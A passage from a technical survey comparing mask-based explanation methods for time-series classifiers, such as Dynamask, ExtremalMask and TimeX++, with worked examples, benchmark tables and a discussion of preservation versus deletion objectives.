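The time step from the worked example, $x = (0.1,\ 1.6,\ 0.5)$, shows why $\lambda_a$ should start low. Only $x_2$ affects the prediction. Take zero as the replacement value, cross-entropy as the prediction loss, and $a = 1/3$, so that the mask should select one input. All three mask entries start at 0.5, so they are tied when the area penalty sorts them, and the one available place may go to $x_1$. The penalty then pushes $m_2$ down with a slope of $\lambda_a$, while the prediction loss pushes it up with a slope of 0.227. If $\lambda_a = 0.1$, the upward push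 is stronger, so $m_2$ rises above the other entries and $x_2$ gets the place at the next sorting. If $\lambda_a = 1$, the downward push is stronger, and the mask settles on $x_1$, which has no effect on the prediction.

A low weight, however, would leave the mask blurred. If the target area were zero, so that the mask should select nothing, $m_2$ would still settle at about 0.68 with $\lambda_a = 0.1$, compared with about 0.03 with $\lambda_a = 10$. With a growing weight, the prediction loss determines the ranking of the entries early on, and the area penalty then pushes them towards 0 or 1. An example in *Attribution Models*, a documentation page for Enguehard's software library time_interpret, increases the weight from 0.1 to 10.

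The masks from 2021 may not have been as close to binary as this suggests. On the Hidden Markov benchmark, 32% of their entries were above 0.5, or about 192 of the 600 in a series. Crabbé and van der Schaar report an AUP of 0.88. If those entries had all been exactly 1 and the rest 0, they would have included about 169 of the 200 relevant inputs, for an AUR of about 0.84, but the reported AUR is 0.70. AUR is the average mask value over the relevant inputs, so the most likely explanation is that many of the entries above 0.5 were still well below 1.

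A single Dynamask mask also covers all 200 of the network's predictions for a series. An input can be important for the prediction at its own step and irrelevant for the other 199, but the mask has only one number for it. That suits the benchmark, whose list of relevant inputs has the same form, but it is less informative for a clinician who asks why the estimated risk jumped at a particular hour. The source code of time_interpret (package name tint) has an option for this case. It copies the series for each time step, blanks out everything after that step, and fits a separate mask to each copy. For one benchmark series, this requires 120,000 mask entries instead of 600.

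### Searching for the smallest mask that works

Crabbé and van der Schaar fit masks with different areas to the same series to find the extremal mask, which is the smallest one whose prediction loss is below the threshold $\varepsilon$.

On the Hidden Markov benchmark, the search tries masks covering between 15% and 35% of the inputs. The upper limit is just above the true share of relevant inputs, one third. A search over this range could not have returned a mask covering half of the inputs, so the resulting 32% coverage is weaker evidence than it looks that the search can discover the right size by itself.

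The threshold for this experiment is also puzzling, because no mask of any size could meet it as stated. Crabbé and van der Schaar give it as 0.9 times the loss of a mask of ones. Such a mask leaves the input unchanged, so the model's output is the original prediction, and no other output has a lower cross-entropy with that prediction. For a predicted probability of 0.832, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.453, but the threshold would be 0.407. The experiment must have used a different threshold or some other way of choosing a mask when every mask fails. If the fallback was the mask with the lowest loss, the chosen mask would usually have had one of the largest areas available, since keeping more of the input generally makes the prediction easier to reproduce.

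The search is slow. Crabbé and van der Schaar report 49.8 seconds per series on this benchmark. At that rate, processing 200 test series one at a time takes about 2.8 hours, and all five repetitions of the experiment take almost 14 hours.

Enguehard's re-implementation saves time by fitting many series and many areas in parallel, but it chooses the area differently. For each area, the code in tint adds up the prediction loss over all the series. It then takes the area with the lowest total and returns the masks of that area for every series. It does not use a threshold to find the smallest mask that is good enough. In the preservation game, a large area will tend to have the lowest total, for the reason just given. Sharing one area does little harm on the Hidden Markov benchmark, since exactly a third of the inputs are relevant in every series. It is harder to justify for intensive-care data,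 where two patients could need masks of very different sizes.

The same code runs in the deletion game, where choosing the area with the lowest prediction loss makes little sense. A good deletion mask should change the prediction a lot, and the area with the lowest loss changed it least. Unless the user supplies a loss with the opposite sign, the function picks a favourable area for preservation and an unfavourable one for deletion, which makes a comparison of the two games unfair. Fitting a single area avoids the problem.

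### Learning the replacement values

ExtremalMask does away with the search over areas and with the fixed averages. It replaces the average in the mixture with the output of a neural network:

$$\Phi(x, m) = m \times x + (1-m)\times NN(x)$$

Enguehard generates the replacement values with a network of gated recurrent units, the same kind of cell used in the models being explained. This network can carry information along the series, so it could learn to put an ordinary spike where one belongs, whereas a local average breaks up a series of regular spikes. It could also learn to output zeros if they work best for a given model.

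Each training step runs the series through the replacement network, mixes the result with the original according to the mask, and runs the model being explained on the mixture. The gradient then updates the mask entries and the weights of the replacement network. As in Dynamask, the mask is a free array of numbers. No network computes it, and only the loss connects its entries. In the tint code for ExtremalMask, the array has the same shape as the set of series to explain, and the function returns it as the explanation when training ends.

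ExtremalMask fits its mask directly as a free array, although the term "learned perturbations" can suggest that a network outputs the mask. Several later methods do train such a network, including TimeX++ and the method of Ma and colleagues, whose penalties appear above. Once trained on a collection of series, the network can produce a mask for a new one in a single pass. However, the mask depends on how well the network generalises, and a pattern that was rare in the training data may get a poor mask. A free array avoids this problem because gradient descent fits it to the series at hand, but the fitting has to start again from 0.5 for each new series.

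All the series in a call to the function share the replacement network's weights, while each series has its own mask. For the 200 test series of the Hidden Markov benchmark, ExtremalMask fits 120,000 mask entries and one small network. In principle, the explanation for one series can depend on which other series the analyst included, because they all influence the network that supplies the replacement values. Dynamask's original procedure does not have this dependence.

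### How the network can empty the mask

The replacement network receives all of $x$, including the values that the mask should hide. Without a further restriction, it can learn to output its own input. If $NN(x) = x$, the mixture equals $x$ for every mask. A mask of all zeros then leaves the prediction unchanged and has no size penalty, so it achieves the best possible value of the objective while marking every input value as unimportant.

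The gradient leads there quite directly. The effect of a mask entry on the altered input is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial m} = x - NN(x)$$

so the closer the network comes to copying a value, the less the prediction loss can tell whether the mask keeps that value. Once the copy is exact, only the size penalty acts on the entry, and it pushes the entry to 0.

Enguehard blocks this shortcut with a penalty on the size of the network's output. The full preservation objective is

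$$\arg\min_{m,\;\Theta}\;\; \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert NN(x)\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(\Phi(x,m))\big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights. The mask penalty moves the altered input towards the network's output, the new penalty moves that output towards zero, and the prediction loss resists both wherever the prediction would suffer. Zero serves as the value that carries no information, which is reasonable for data with a mean of zero and less so for a feature where zero itself would be a striking reading.

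The new penalty makes copying expensive, but it does not rule it out. Keeping an input costs $\lambda_1$, because its mask entry rises from 0 to 1. Copying it through the network costs $\lambda_2$ times its absolute value. Copying is therefore the cheaper way to preserve an input whenever

$$|x_{t,i}| < \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}$$

In the worked example, let $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.05$. If $x_2 = 1.6$, keeping it adds 0.05 to the loss, copying it adds 0.08, and replacing it with zero adds 0.24 by increasing the cross-entropy, so the mask should keep it. If $x_2 = 0.6$, keeping it still adds 0.05, but copying it adds 0.03 and replacing it with zero adds 0.043. Copying now adds the least, so the mask entry goes to 0, although the model relies on $x_2$ exactly as before.

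With equal weights, the inputs at risk on the Hidden Markov benchmark are the relevant ones with an absolute value below 1, which are about 28% of the relevant inputs given the printed means and variances. A network that copied all of these values and no others would have an AUR of at most 0.72. ExtremalMask's reported AUR is 0.781, so the real network does not fully exploit the loophole. To do so, it would have to identify which feature matters at each step and reproduce its value exactly, which is difficult for a small network that starts with no knowledge of either.

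The network seems to learn something much simpler. Two groups tried to reproduce Enguehard's results in 2024. One of them, Bant and colleagues, plotted the learned replacement values in *On the Reproducibility of: "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* and found that in the preservation game they mostly resemble a constant zero signal. The objective would produce this result if preserving the prediction depended nearly entirely on the mask. Where a mask entry is 1, the replacement value has no effect on the altered input, so only the penalty acts on it. Where an input is irrelevant, the replacement value has hardly any effect on the prediction, so the penalty can again shrink it to zero.

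ExtremalMask would then be close to a plain preservation mask with zeros as replacement values. The tint library offers that version by default. According to the documentation, the replacement network is optional, and the code uses zero as the baseline unless the user supplies something else. Users who want the method as Enguehard described it have to pass in a recurrent network.

The library's default training settings can leave an ExtremalMask mask close to its starting values. Both Dynamask and ExtremalMask use Adam, an optimiser whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. By default, the learning rate is 0.001 and training lasts 100 passes over the data. If the series fit into one batch, an ExtremalMask entry that starts at 0.5 can move only about 0.1, so the finished mask lies between about 0.4 and 0.6. The ranking of the inputs might still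 be informative, but AUP and AUR would be close to meaningless. The documentation's example for ExtremalMask sets the learning rate to 0.01, which is enough for an entry to reach 0 or 1.

### Choosing the two weights

ExtremalMask has no target area, so the size of its masks depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Enguehard tested a grid of values for both and chose 1 for each, which is also the library's default.

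In the table in the previous section, AUP and AUR both collapse at $\lambda_1 = 10$. The penalty on the mask is one reason, and copying may be another. With $\lambda_2$ still at 1, copying a reading adds a smaller penalty than keeping it whenever its absolute value is below 10, which is true of every reading in this benchmark. The mask could therefore be nearly empty because no input is worth its penalty, or because the network preserves the prediction instead. Both would give the same low AUR. At $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, copying has the smaller penalty only for readings within 0.1 of zero, which are about 2% of the relevant inputs and barely affect the label. When tuning the method on new data, the ratio of the two weights is thus as important as their size, and inspecting the network's output will show which of the two failures has occurred.

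ExtremalMask was tuned on known answers, but Dynamask had a similar advantage, since its areas on the same benchmark stop just above the correct answer. Both methods' scores describe how well they can do when the analyst already has a good idea of how many inputs matter. Without that knowledge, ExtremalMask's weights are arguably harder to guess than an area, since a clinician could at least discuss what an area means.

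### The 2023 comparison on the synthetic benchmark

Enguehard compared ExtremalMask with Dynamask and other explanation methods on the Hidden Markov benchmark. The table shows the 2023 results for the two mask methods beside the scores that Crabbé and van der Schaar published for Dynamask in 2021.

| Method | Reported by | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88 | 0.70 |
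| Dynamask, run again | Enguehard | 0.711 | 0.763 |
| ExtremalMask, preservation game | Enguehard | 0.885 | 0.781 |

ExtremalMask's improvement over Dynamask depends on which Dynamask scores are used. Compared with Enguehard's own run of Dynamask, nearly all of the gain is in precision, with AUP higher by 0.17 and AUR by only 0.02. Compared with the 2021 scores, precision is the same and recall is higher by 0.08. The 0.02 difference in AUR is too small to mean much, since ExtremalMask's own AUR was about 0.75 in the grid and 0.781 in the main comparison, apparently with the same weights.

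In a footnote, Enguehard attributes the gap between the two sets of Dynamask scores to problems in the published Dynamask code, citing issues 4, 8 and 9 on its issue tracker. The footnote does not describe these issues, so it is unclear whether the errors inflated the 2021 scores or whether part of the gap comes from the new implementation. If the errors inflated the 2021 scores, 0.711 is the better estimate of Dynamask's precision.

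How tint chooses the mask area could well explain some of the difference between the two runs. AUP fell by 0.17 and AUR rose by 0.06, as would be expected if the new masks were larger. tint's rule takes the lowest total loss, which favours larger masks, whereas the 2021 rule, as Crabbé and van der Schaar describe it, favours the smallest adequate mask. But the library's example for Dynamask only tries areas from 0.25 to 0.34, and masks of those sizes could still reach high precision, so some of the drop in AUP must come from selecting the wrong inputs.

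The replacement rule is a plausible cause. The same example uses the Gaussian blur with $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, which, as calculated above, barely changes a typical reading of the relevant feature in state 1. Blurring that reading therefore has little effect on the prediction, so the loss only slightly favors keeping it over an irrelevant one. Replacing readings with zeros avoids this problem on the benchmark. If ExtremalMask's network mostly outputs zeros, the method's higher precision could come mainly from the zeros themselves rather than from learning them.

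The two methods also control mask size differently: Dynamask uses an area constraint and ExtremalMask an L1 penalty. Comparing them therefore cannot isolate the effect of learning the replacement values. Isolating it would require running ExtremalMask with the network switched off and everything else unchanged, or running Dynamask with zeros as the replacement values.

The ranking has held up. Bant and colleagues found notable discrepancies with the published numbers in many of their experiments, but ExtremalMask still consistently beat all the baselines, including on a weather dataset that Enguehard had not used. The other group, Fan, Cadigan and colleagues (2024), also found discrepancies in *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, but concluded that their results generally support the original ones. They also checked the altered inputs on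 a synthetic dataset and found no sign that these were off-distribution.

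## The case for preserving the prediction

Dynamask and ExtremalMask both use the preservation objective by default, but for different reasons. For Dynamask, Crabbé and van der Schaar argue from the purpose of a mask that if the marked inputs explain the prediction, keeping them should preserve it. Enguehard argues, more practically, that the deletion objective is hard to optimise.

### A definite target

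In the preservation game, the desired output is known from the start. If the model gives a probability of 0.832, a good mask keeps it at 0.832. In the deletion game, the output only has to be "far" from the original, and Enguehard objects that it is unclear what "far" should mean. To run the deletion game, Enguehard had to choose a target and used the model's output on a series of zeros.

The difficulty is easiest to see in regression. Suppose a model forecasts a temperature of 12 degrees, and would forecast 10 degrees from replacement values alone. Two readings each raise the forecast by 3 degrees, and a third lowers it by 4. If the prediction loss is the squared error and the mask may mark one reading, deletion marks the third, which moves the forecast to 16. If the mask may mark two, deletion marks the other two, which moves the forecast to 6. Even with fixed replacement values, allowing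 one more reading changes the entire mask, because the largest possible change in the forecast is now a decrease instead of an increase.

Deletion can have a definite target, though. Fong and Vedaldi's original version pushes the score of one class towards zero. The 2026 version of TimeX++, in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, has a counterfactual mode that looks for changes that switch the prediction to another chosen class. On LowVar, a synthetic dataset with four classes, it reached the chosen class in 98.5% of attempts while marking 17.5% of the inputs. Training takes longer with more target classes. The method can add evidence for the new class as well as remove evidence for the old one, so it also differs somewhat from the deletion game.

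A definite target makes optimisation easier, but it does not show that sufficiency is the right notion of importance. In the temperature example, the best single reading to preserve is one of the two that raise the forecast. Keeping only that reading gives 13 degrees, one degree from the target, while keeping only the third gives 6. The preservation mask therefore omits the third reading, even though it has the largest individual effect. That is reasonable if the user wants a small set of readings that reproduces the forecast, but misleading if the user wants to know which readings influenced it most.

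### A loss with a floor

Preservation minimises a loss whose lowest possible value is known. With cross-entropy and an original probability of 0.832, for example, that value is 0.453. Deletion maximises the same loss, and cross-entropy has no upper limit.

The table uses the time step from the worked example, where $x_2 = 1.6$ and the probability of label 1 is $\sigma(x_2)$. It shows the effect of letting a network replace $x_2$ with any value. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

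| Value replacing $x_2$ | Probability of label 1 | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (unchanged) | 0.832 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 8.3 | 0.45 |
| −100 | almost 0 | 83 | 0.45 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 17 | 0.06 |

Changing the replacement value from −10 to −100 barely changes the probability but makes the cross-entropy ten times higher. In the last row, replacing $x_2$ with 100 makes the model more certain of its original class, yet the cross-entropy is twice as high as with −10. Maximising the cross-entropy therefore rewards extreme replacement values, whether or not they destroy the prediction.

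The slope of the loss explains why the replacement values diverge under deletion. If $p$ is the original probability and $q$ the new one, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds is $q-p$. This is almost zero near the original output, so preservation makes smaller and smaller changes as it approaches its target. Under deletion, $q$ falls towards zero and the slope approaches $-p$, here −0.832, so each further unit decrease in the log-odds raises the cross-entropy by nearly the same amount.

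Extreme values can also make the mask uninformative. With $m_2 = 0.99$, the mask shows only 1% of $x_2$ as replaced. But if the network outputs −1,158, the mixture is still about −10 and the cross-entropy is about 8.3. The size penalty is only 0.01 times its weight, so the method can destroy the prediction while marking almost none of the input.

Fixed replacement values prevent all of this. If the replacement is zero, $x_2$ can only move between 1.6 and 0, and the cross-entropy cannot exceed 0.69. Averages of nearby readings also stay within the range of the series. The deletion variant of Dynamask maximises cross-entropy, but its use of averages limits how large the cross-entropy can get. The lack of a lower bound on the loss is therefore a reason not to combine deletion with learned replacement values, but little reason to reject deletion in general.

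Even with learned values, the danger depends on the model and the penalties. Enguehard's deletion objective keeps the penalty on the size of the network's output. With a penalty weight of 1, replacing $x_2$ with −10 instead of 0 adds 10 to the penalty and only 7.6 to the cross-entropy, so the objective favours 0. It would favour −10 if the model's log-odds rose by two for each unit of $x_2$. In a recurrent network with GRU cells, the state of each cell stays between −1 and 1, so with an ordinary linear output layer the log-odds are bounded.

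A bounded loss also stops the values from becoming ever more extreme, but it does not make them reasonable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence no longer favours −100 over −10, but is still about seven times higher at −10 than at 0. Bounding the loss also does not prevent adversarial noise, which consists of small, meaningless alterations that exploit weaknesses of the classifier. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* warns that pursuing a changed label alone can produce such noise.

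Learned values can make deletion change the input too much, but with preservation the risk is that they change it too little, because the replacement network can copy the inputs that the mask should keep. In Enguehard's tests of the two penalty weights, with the weight on the mask at 1, lowering the weight on the network's output from 1 to 0.1 reduced AUR from 0.75 to 0.08, although AUP rose to 0.95. The penalty for marking an input had not changed, so the network had probably begun to supply most of the information.

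### An explanation that a reader can check

A small sufficient set is easy to test, because anyone with access to the model can keep the marked inputs, replace the rest and check whether the prediction stays the same. If a model predicts an 80% risk of death for a patient, and 40 of the 1,488 values are enough to reproduce that figure, a clinician can concentrate on those 40.

Users can test a deletion mask in a similar way, but the result explains less of the prediction. If replacing 40 values lowers the predicted risk from 80% to 45%, those values mattered, but the clinician still does not know which of the other 1,448 values account for the remaining 45%, or whether the replacement values contribute to it.

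However, what counts as sufficient depends on the replacement values. Suppose the model predicts a 5% risk for another patient, and also for a record made up entirely of average values. The smallest sufficient set is then empty, because the model gives the same prediction without any of the patient's own values. This result is correct, but it is of little help to a clinician who wants to know why the model predicts a low risk for this patient.

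The check also works less well when mask values lie between 0 and 1. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, describe a model that responds to one value being larger than all the others. If that value is 10, another is 2, and the replacement is zero, mask values of 0.5 and 0.9 turn them into 5 and 1.8. The larger value is still larger, so the prediction stays the same, but the mask ranks the wrong input first. A size penalty would normally lower the 0.9, but the prediction loss alone does not. Queen and colleagues therefore use on/off masks.

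A subset can even reveal the prediction without explaining it. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the signalling problem. For example, a network that produces masks could keep the first reading whenever the model predicts class A and the last reading whenever it predicts class B. The position of the kept reading would reveal the class perfectly, even if neither reading influenced the model. *TimeX++* therefore requires the original classifier, which was not trained to infer the class from that position, to give the same output on the altered series.

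TimeX, the method of Queen and colleagues, does not meet that requirement. To avoid giving the original model off-distribution inputs, it trains a copy of the model's encoder on masked series, so the preserved prediction comes from the copy. Liu and colleagues object that the copy may learn to read the signal, and that matching the model's behaviour does not guarantee a matching explanation. TimeX++ uses the original classifier, but feeds it a series produced by a generator network. A reader who keeps the marked inputs and fills the gaps with zeros is running a different test, which may not preserve the prediction.

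### How common preservation is in recent work

*ShapeX* (2025) divides perturbation methods into those with fixed masks and those with optimised masks, and names three with optimised masks: Dynamask, TimeX and TimeX++. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, comparing its own method with eleven others. The table covers both lists, the methods the two papers propose, and the 2026 version of TimeX++.

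| Method | Learns a mask over the inputs | What it does to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | Yes | Both: preserves by default, deletes in the clinical experiment |
| TimeX | Yes | Preserves, on a retrained copy of the model |
| TimeX++ (2024) | Yes | Preserves |
| TimeX++ (2026) | Yes | Both: preserves in one mode, moves to a chosen class in the other |
| StartGrad, ORTE | Yes | Probably preserve |
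| Integrated Gradients, SGT-GRAD, TIMING | No | Neither: they score inputs using gradients |
| WinIT, CoRTX | No | Neither: they compute or learn importance scores |
| CounTS | No | Changes it, to generate counterfactuals |
| ShapeX | No | Neither: it averages the effects of keeping and replacing segments |
| TimeSAE | No | Both, using learned concepts |

StartGrad and ORTE are the least certain entries. Oublal and colleagues describe StartGrad as balancing the damage done by masking against the complexity of the representation, and ORTE as retaining an optimal amount of information. Both descriptions fit preservation better than deletion. Yan and Wang introduced CounTS in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*. It is a prediction model that produces its own explanations, so it does not fit a mask to a separate model.

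There are four clear mask objectives if the two versions of TimeX++ are counted separately. Two only preserve the prediction, two both preserve and delete it, and none only deletes it. Preservation is therefore the norm in this group, but the group is small and its methods are closely related. The 2024 version of TimeX++ adopts the Jensen–Shannon loss from TimeX, cites Fong and Vedaldi for the preservation game, and shares some authors with the 2026 version. Outside this group, the 2026 method of Ma and colleagues looks for inputs that are both sufficient and necessary.

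TimeX's target is also less definite than the label "preserves" suggests. Its printed loss compares pairs of series and trains the copy to give two series very different predictions if the original model does. For two classes, a copy that swapped every label would satisfy this term perfectly. The later TimeX++ loss avoids this problem by comparing each prediction directly with the original.

Good benchmark results might seem to justify the preference, since both versions of TimeX++ do well in their own comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested the contribution of the preservation term by removing it. The 2026 paper repeats the test on three datasets, with these AUPRC scores:

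| Dataset | Full method | Without the preservation term |
|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes (synthetic) | 0.891 | 0.225 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 0.759 | 0.095 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 0.660 | 0.621 |

The method needs the term to find the right inputs on the synthetic data, but the term makes little difference on the ECG recordings. No other term in the printed objective involves the classifier, so the masks that scored 0.621 came from a network trained without feedback from the model it was supposed to explain. They still scored higher than TimeX, which reached 0.472. The reference answer for this dataset is the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, and a method may be able to find that spike because it stands out. A high ECG score is therefore weak evidence that a mask is faithful to the classifier, and even weaker evidence for preserving the prediction.

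Oublal and colleagues come closer to comparing the two games. Their method, TimeSAE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a series into a few active patterns, or concepts, and rebuilds it from them. One term of its loss keeps the model's prediction the same on the rebuilt series, and another trains it on counterfactuals, made by altering concepts so that the prediction changes. On FreqShapes the full method has an AUPRC of 0.741. This falls to 0.531 without the preservation term and to 0.638 without the counterfactual term, so preservation contributes more here, though the method does best with both. The result may not carry over to masks, because altering a learned concept can change the whole series, while a deletion mask replaces individual readings.

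## The case for deleting the prediction

A small set of readings can reproduce a prediction even when the model would have made the same prediction without them. Supporters of deletion argue that such readings poorly explain why the model made the prediction. They prefer to find the inputs whose removal would change it.

### Necessity as the meaning of "because"

If a doctor says that a patient is in intensive care because of low blood pressure, most people understand that the patient would not be there with normal blood pressure. Ma and colleagues build on this sense of "because", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised as a "what-if" question: would the outcome fail to occur if the factor were absent? They define the probability of necessity of a mask $M$ as

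$$\mathrm{PN}(M) = P\big(\hat y_{\text{replace}} \neq \hat y \;\big|\; \hat y_{\text{keep}} = \hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts from the original series. The model predicts $\hat y_{\text{keep}}$ when it receives only the marked inputs and $\hat y_{\text{replace}}$ when it receives everything except them. The replacement values are drawn at random, so sufficiency and necessity are expressed as probabilities. Suppose keeping the marked inputs preserves the class in 80 of 100 draws, and replacing them changes the class in 60 of those 80. The probability of necessity is then 60/80, or 0.75, and the probability that the inputs are both sufficient and necessary is 60/100, or 0.6.

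Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that detects heart attacks from an electrocardiogram. The trace contains ST elevation, a raised segment that indicates a heart attack, and a matching dip in the opposite leads. They suppose that either segment alone preserves the prediction, but that only masking the elevation reverses it. Both can be true only if the rest of the recording makes the model less likely to predict a heart attack. Otherwise, the dip would still preserve the prediction when the elevation was masked.

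To see how the two games would treat this case, suppose the elevation adds 3 to the log-odds of a heart attack, the dip adds 1, the rest of the recording subtracts 2, and replaced values contribute nothing. The model's log-odds are then 2, a probability of 0.88. The table gives the cross-entropy with that original prediction.

| Segment | Log-odds with only this segment | Cross-entropy | Log-odds without this segment | Cross-entropy |
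|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 3 | 0.41 | −1 | 1.19 |
| Dip | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |

Preservation minimises the first cross-entropy and barely distinguishes the segments. Keeping only the elevation removes the evidence against a heart attack, which makes the model overconfident. The loss penalises this almost as much as the confidence lost by keeping only the dip. Deletion maximises the second cross-entropy and clearly selects the elevation.

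Ma and colleagues also compared masks from TimeX, TimeX++ and their own method, TimePNS, on a real recording from the Epilepsy dataset. Each mask marked half of the time steps, and all three preserved the prediction well. Replacing the marked steps lowered the model's confidence by 0.740 for TimePNS and 0.514 for TimeX++, but by only 0.001 for TimeX. The half that TimeX marked was therefore sufficient for the prediction but hardly necessary. They chose this single recording as an illustration.

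In a broader test, Ma and colleagues compared TimePNS with a competitor by replacing only the positions that were in the top 25% for one method but not the other. In most settings, replacing the positions unique to TimePNS had the larger effect on the probability of the true class. TimePNS also had the highest AUPRC on all three synthetic datasets, for example 0.746 on SeqComb-MV compared with 0.688 for TimeX. Its AUR was lower than that of TimeX++ on all three, as one might expect from a method designed to discard unnecessary inputs. But TimePNS first learns a preservation mask and then refines it, so these results support checking for necessity as well as sufficiency, and are weaker evidence for deletion alone.

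### Leaving most of the series alone

Deletion also changes less of the input than preservation. At an area of 10%, a deletion mask replaces about 149 of a MIMIC-III patient's 1,488 inputs, while a preservation mask of the same size replaces the other 1,339. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) observes that a photograph looks very similar to the original after deletion, because only a few pixels have to change.

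This should reduce the risk of an off-distribution input but not eliminate it. For example, replacing one hour of a steadily rising heart rate with an average creates a sudden drop that no patient would show. Ma and colleagues warn that altering individual readings can break the dependencies between them. TimePNS therefore encodes the series as a set of hidden factors, changes one factor at one point in time, and computes how the change would affect the others from then on. It then converts the factors back into a series and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls.

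The altered series should be more realistic if the method has learned the dependencies correctly. But changing a factor early in the record can alter every later reading, so the method loses some of deletion's advantage of leaving most of the series as observed. The repeated interventions also require a lot of computation, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Early results on photographs

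Fong and Vedaldi made deletion their main formulation in 2017 because they wanted a mask that showed why a network recognises an object, without highlighting inessential evidence. In a photograph of a CD player, other saliency methods also highlighted the speakers beside it, but the deletion mask did not. In a picture that the network classified as chocolate sauce, the mask selected a spoon rather than the jar of sauce a person might have expected. Blurring the spoon and the jar separately by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures for this class contained more spoons than jars.

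They also used an image of a truck to show that a plausible heat map can be wrong. A competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the model's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the deletion mask lowered the probability substantially.

To test whether their masks were small enough, Fong and Vedaldi cut off each saliency map at a series of thresholds and drew the tightest box around what remained. They blurred the image inside each box and recorded the class score. For every method, they found the smallest box that suppressed the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%, counting a fully blurred picture as 100%. On average, their deletion masks gave smaller boxes than every other kind of saliency map tested, at all four levels. This is good evidence that the optimisation worked, but the comparison did not include preservation masks.

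The masks did less well at pointing to objects. On about 20,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, the highest point of the map fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best method and 27.9% for always choosing the centre. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected deletion to be competitive here, because the smallest region that suppresses a class may be a minor part of the object or a misleading clue such as the spoon. Two years later, Fong and colleagues made preservation their default, including for the pointing test.

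Wagner and colleagues ran both games with a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel. They found that deletion generally gave sparser masks and produced the most fine-grained explanations. In their view, removing the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. They give the example of a dog, where a small change may be enough to shift the prediction from one breed to another, but producing a particular prediction requires enough evidence for that breed.

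Deletion also usually needed the fewest optimisation steps, since the mask starts at 1 everywhere and few values have to change. This starting point does not seem to explain the sparsity, because optimising the same objective from a mask of zeros gave similar masks. But Wagner and colleagues compared the games by eye, and they used the negative class probability as the loss for deletion and cross-entropy for preservation. They also tried different weights for the size penalty until the predicted class changed for deletion, and until the original class had the highest probability for preservation. These choices could partly explain the sparser masks.

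Fine-grained masks make it easier for the optimiser to exploit weaknesses in the network. Earlier methods prevented this with coarse or smooth masks, which would have defeated the purpose here. Wagner and colleagues instead compare the activation of each neuron on the altered image, $h(e)$, with its activation on the original, $h(x)$. For a neuron with a positive activation, they require

$$0 \le h(e) \le h(x)$$

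and they apply the mirror image of this rule to negative activations. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original, the altered image may reduce it towards 0 but not raise it to 3. When a neuron is outside these limits, the method discards the part of the gradient that passes through it. The network itself stays the same.

They tested this defence by trying to produce evidence for a class that was not in the photograph. They succeeded for all 1,000 photographs on each of four networks without the defence, but with it for only 0.2% on one network and none on the other three. The test used a version of the preservation game that starts from an empty mask, so it shows that the defence stops the optimiser from creating false evidence. It does not directly measure whether deletion masks destroy real evidence by unnatural means, a problem Fong and Vedaldi had already encountered.

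Deletion masks also helped find small lesions in photographs of the retina. Wagner and colleagues detected small red dots in 86% of the images that contained them, requiring a 50% overlap between the mask and the doctors' markings. An earlier method with a comparable setup had detected them in 50%. That method used coarse heat maps, so much of the gain probably comes from the masks' finer resolution.

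Image researchers now study the two questions together. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores saliency methods by how quickly the class score rises as important pixels appear, minus how slowly it falls as they disappear. It also reports the smallest change that alters the predicted class, much as Fong and Vedaldi did with their boxes.

### Dynamask's clinical masks

The literature usually cites Dynamask as a preservation method, so it is easy to overlook that Crabbé and van der Schaar used the deletion variant on MIMIC-III. For each patient, they fitted a mask with an area of 0.1 by maximising the cross-entropy between the original and altered predictions. With the details of this experiment filled in, the objective is

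$$\min_M\; \sum_c f_c(X)\ln f_c(X') + \lambda_a\,\lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M)-r_{0.1}\rVert^2$$

$$x'_{t,i} = (1-m_{t,i})\,x_{t,i} + m_{t,i}\,\mu_{t,i}$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is a moving average and the first term is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed.

The moving average extends 48 hours on either side, but the record is only 48 hours long. If the average covers only hours that exist, $\mu_{t,i}$ is the patient's average for that feature over the whole record. The test replaces the highest-ranked inputs with this average. The mask is therefore optimised for the same cross-entropy score used to evaluate it in the experiment, except that its objective uses the original probabilities instead of the predicted class.

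This is a sensible choice if the user wants to know which tenth of the record would change the prediction most when replaced by the patient's averages. It makes the comparison less fair, because the competing methods did not optimise for that question. The inputs Dynamask selected had the largest effect in the 2021 results. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), rankings on tests of this kind are highly sensitive to the replacement values, so using the same average in training and testing could well have helped Dynamask.

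Even so, the masks rarely reversed a prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that accuracy stayed high and conclude that replacing inputs with their time average seldom produces a counterfactual. A deletion mask can therefore find the most influential inputs without finding a set necessary for the predicted class.

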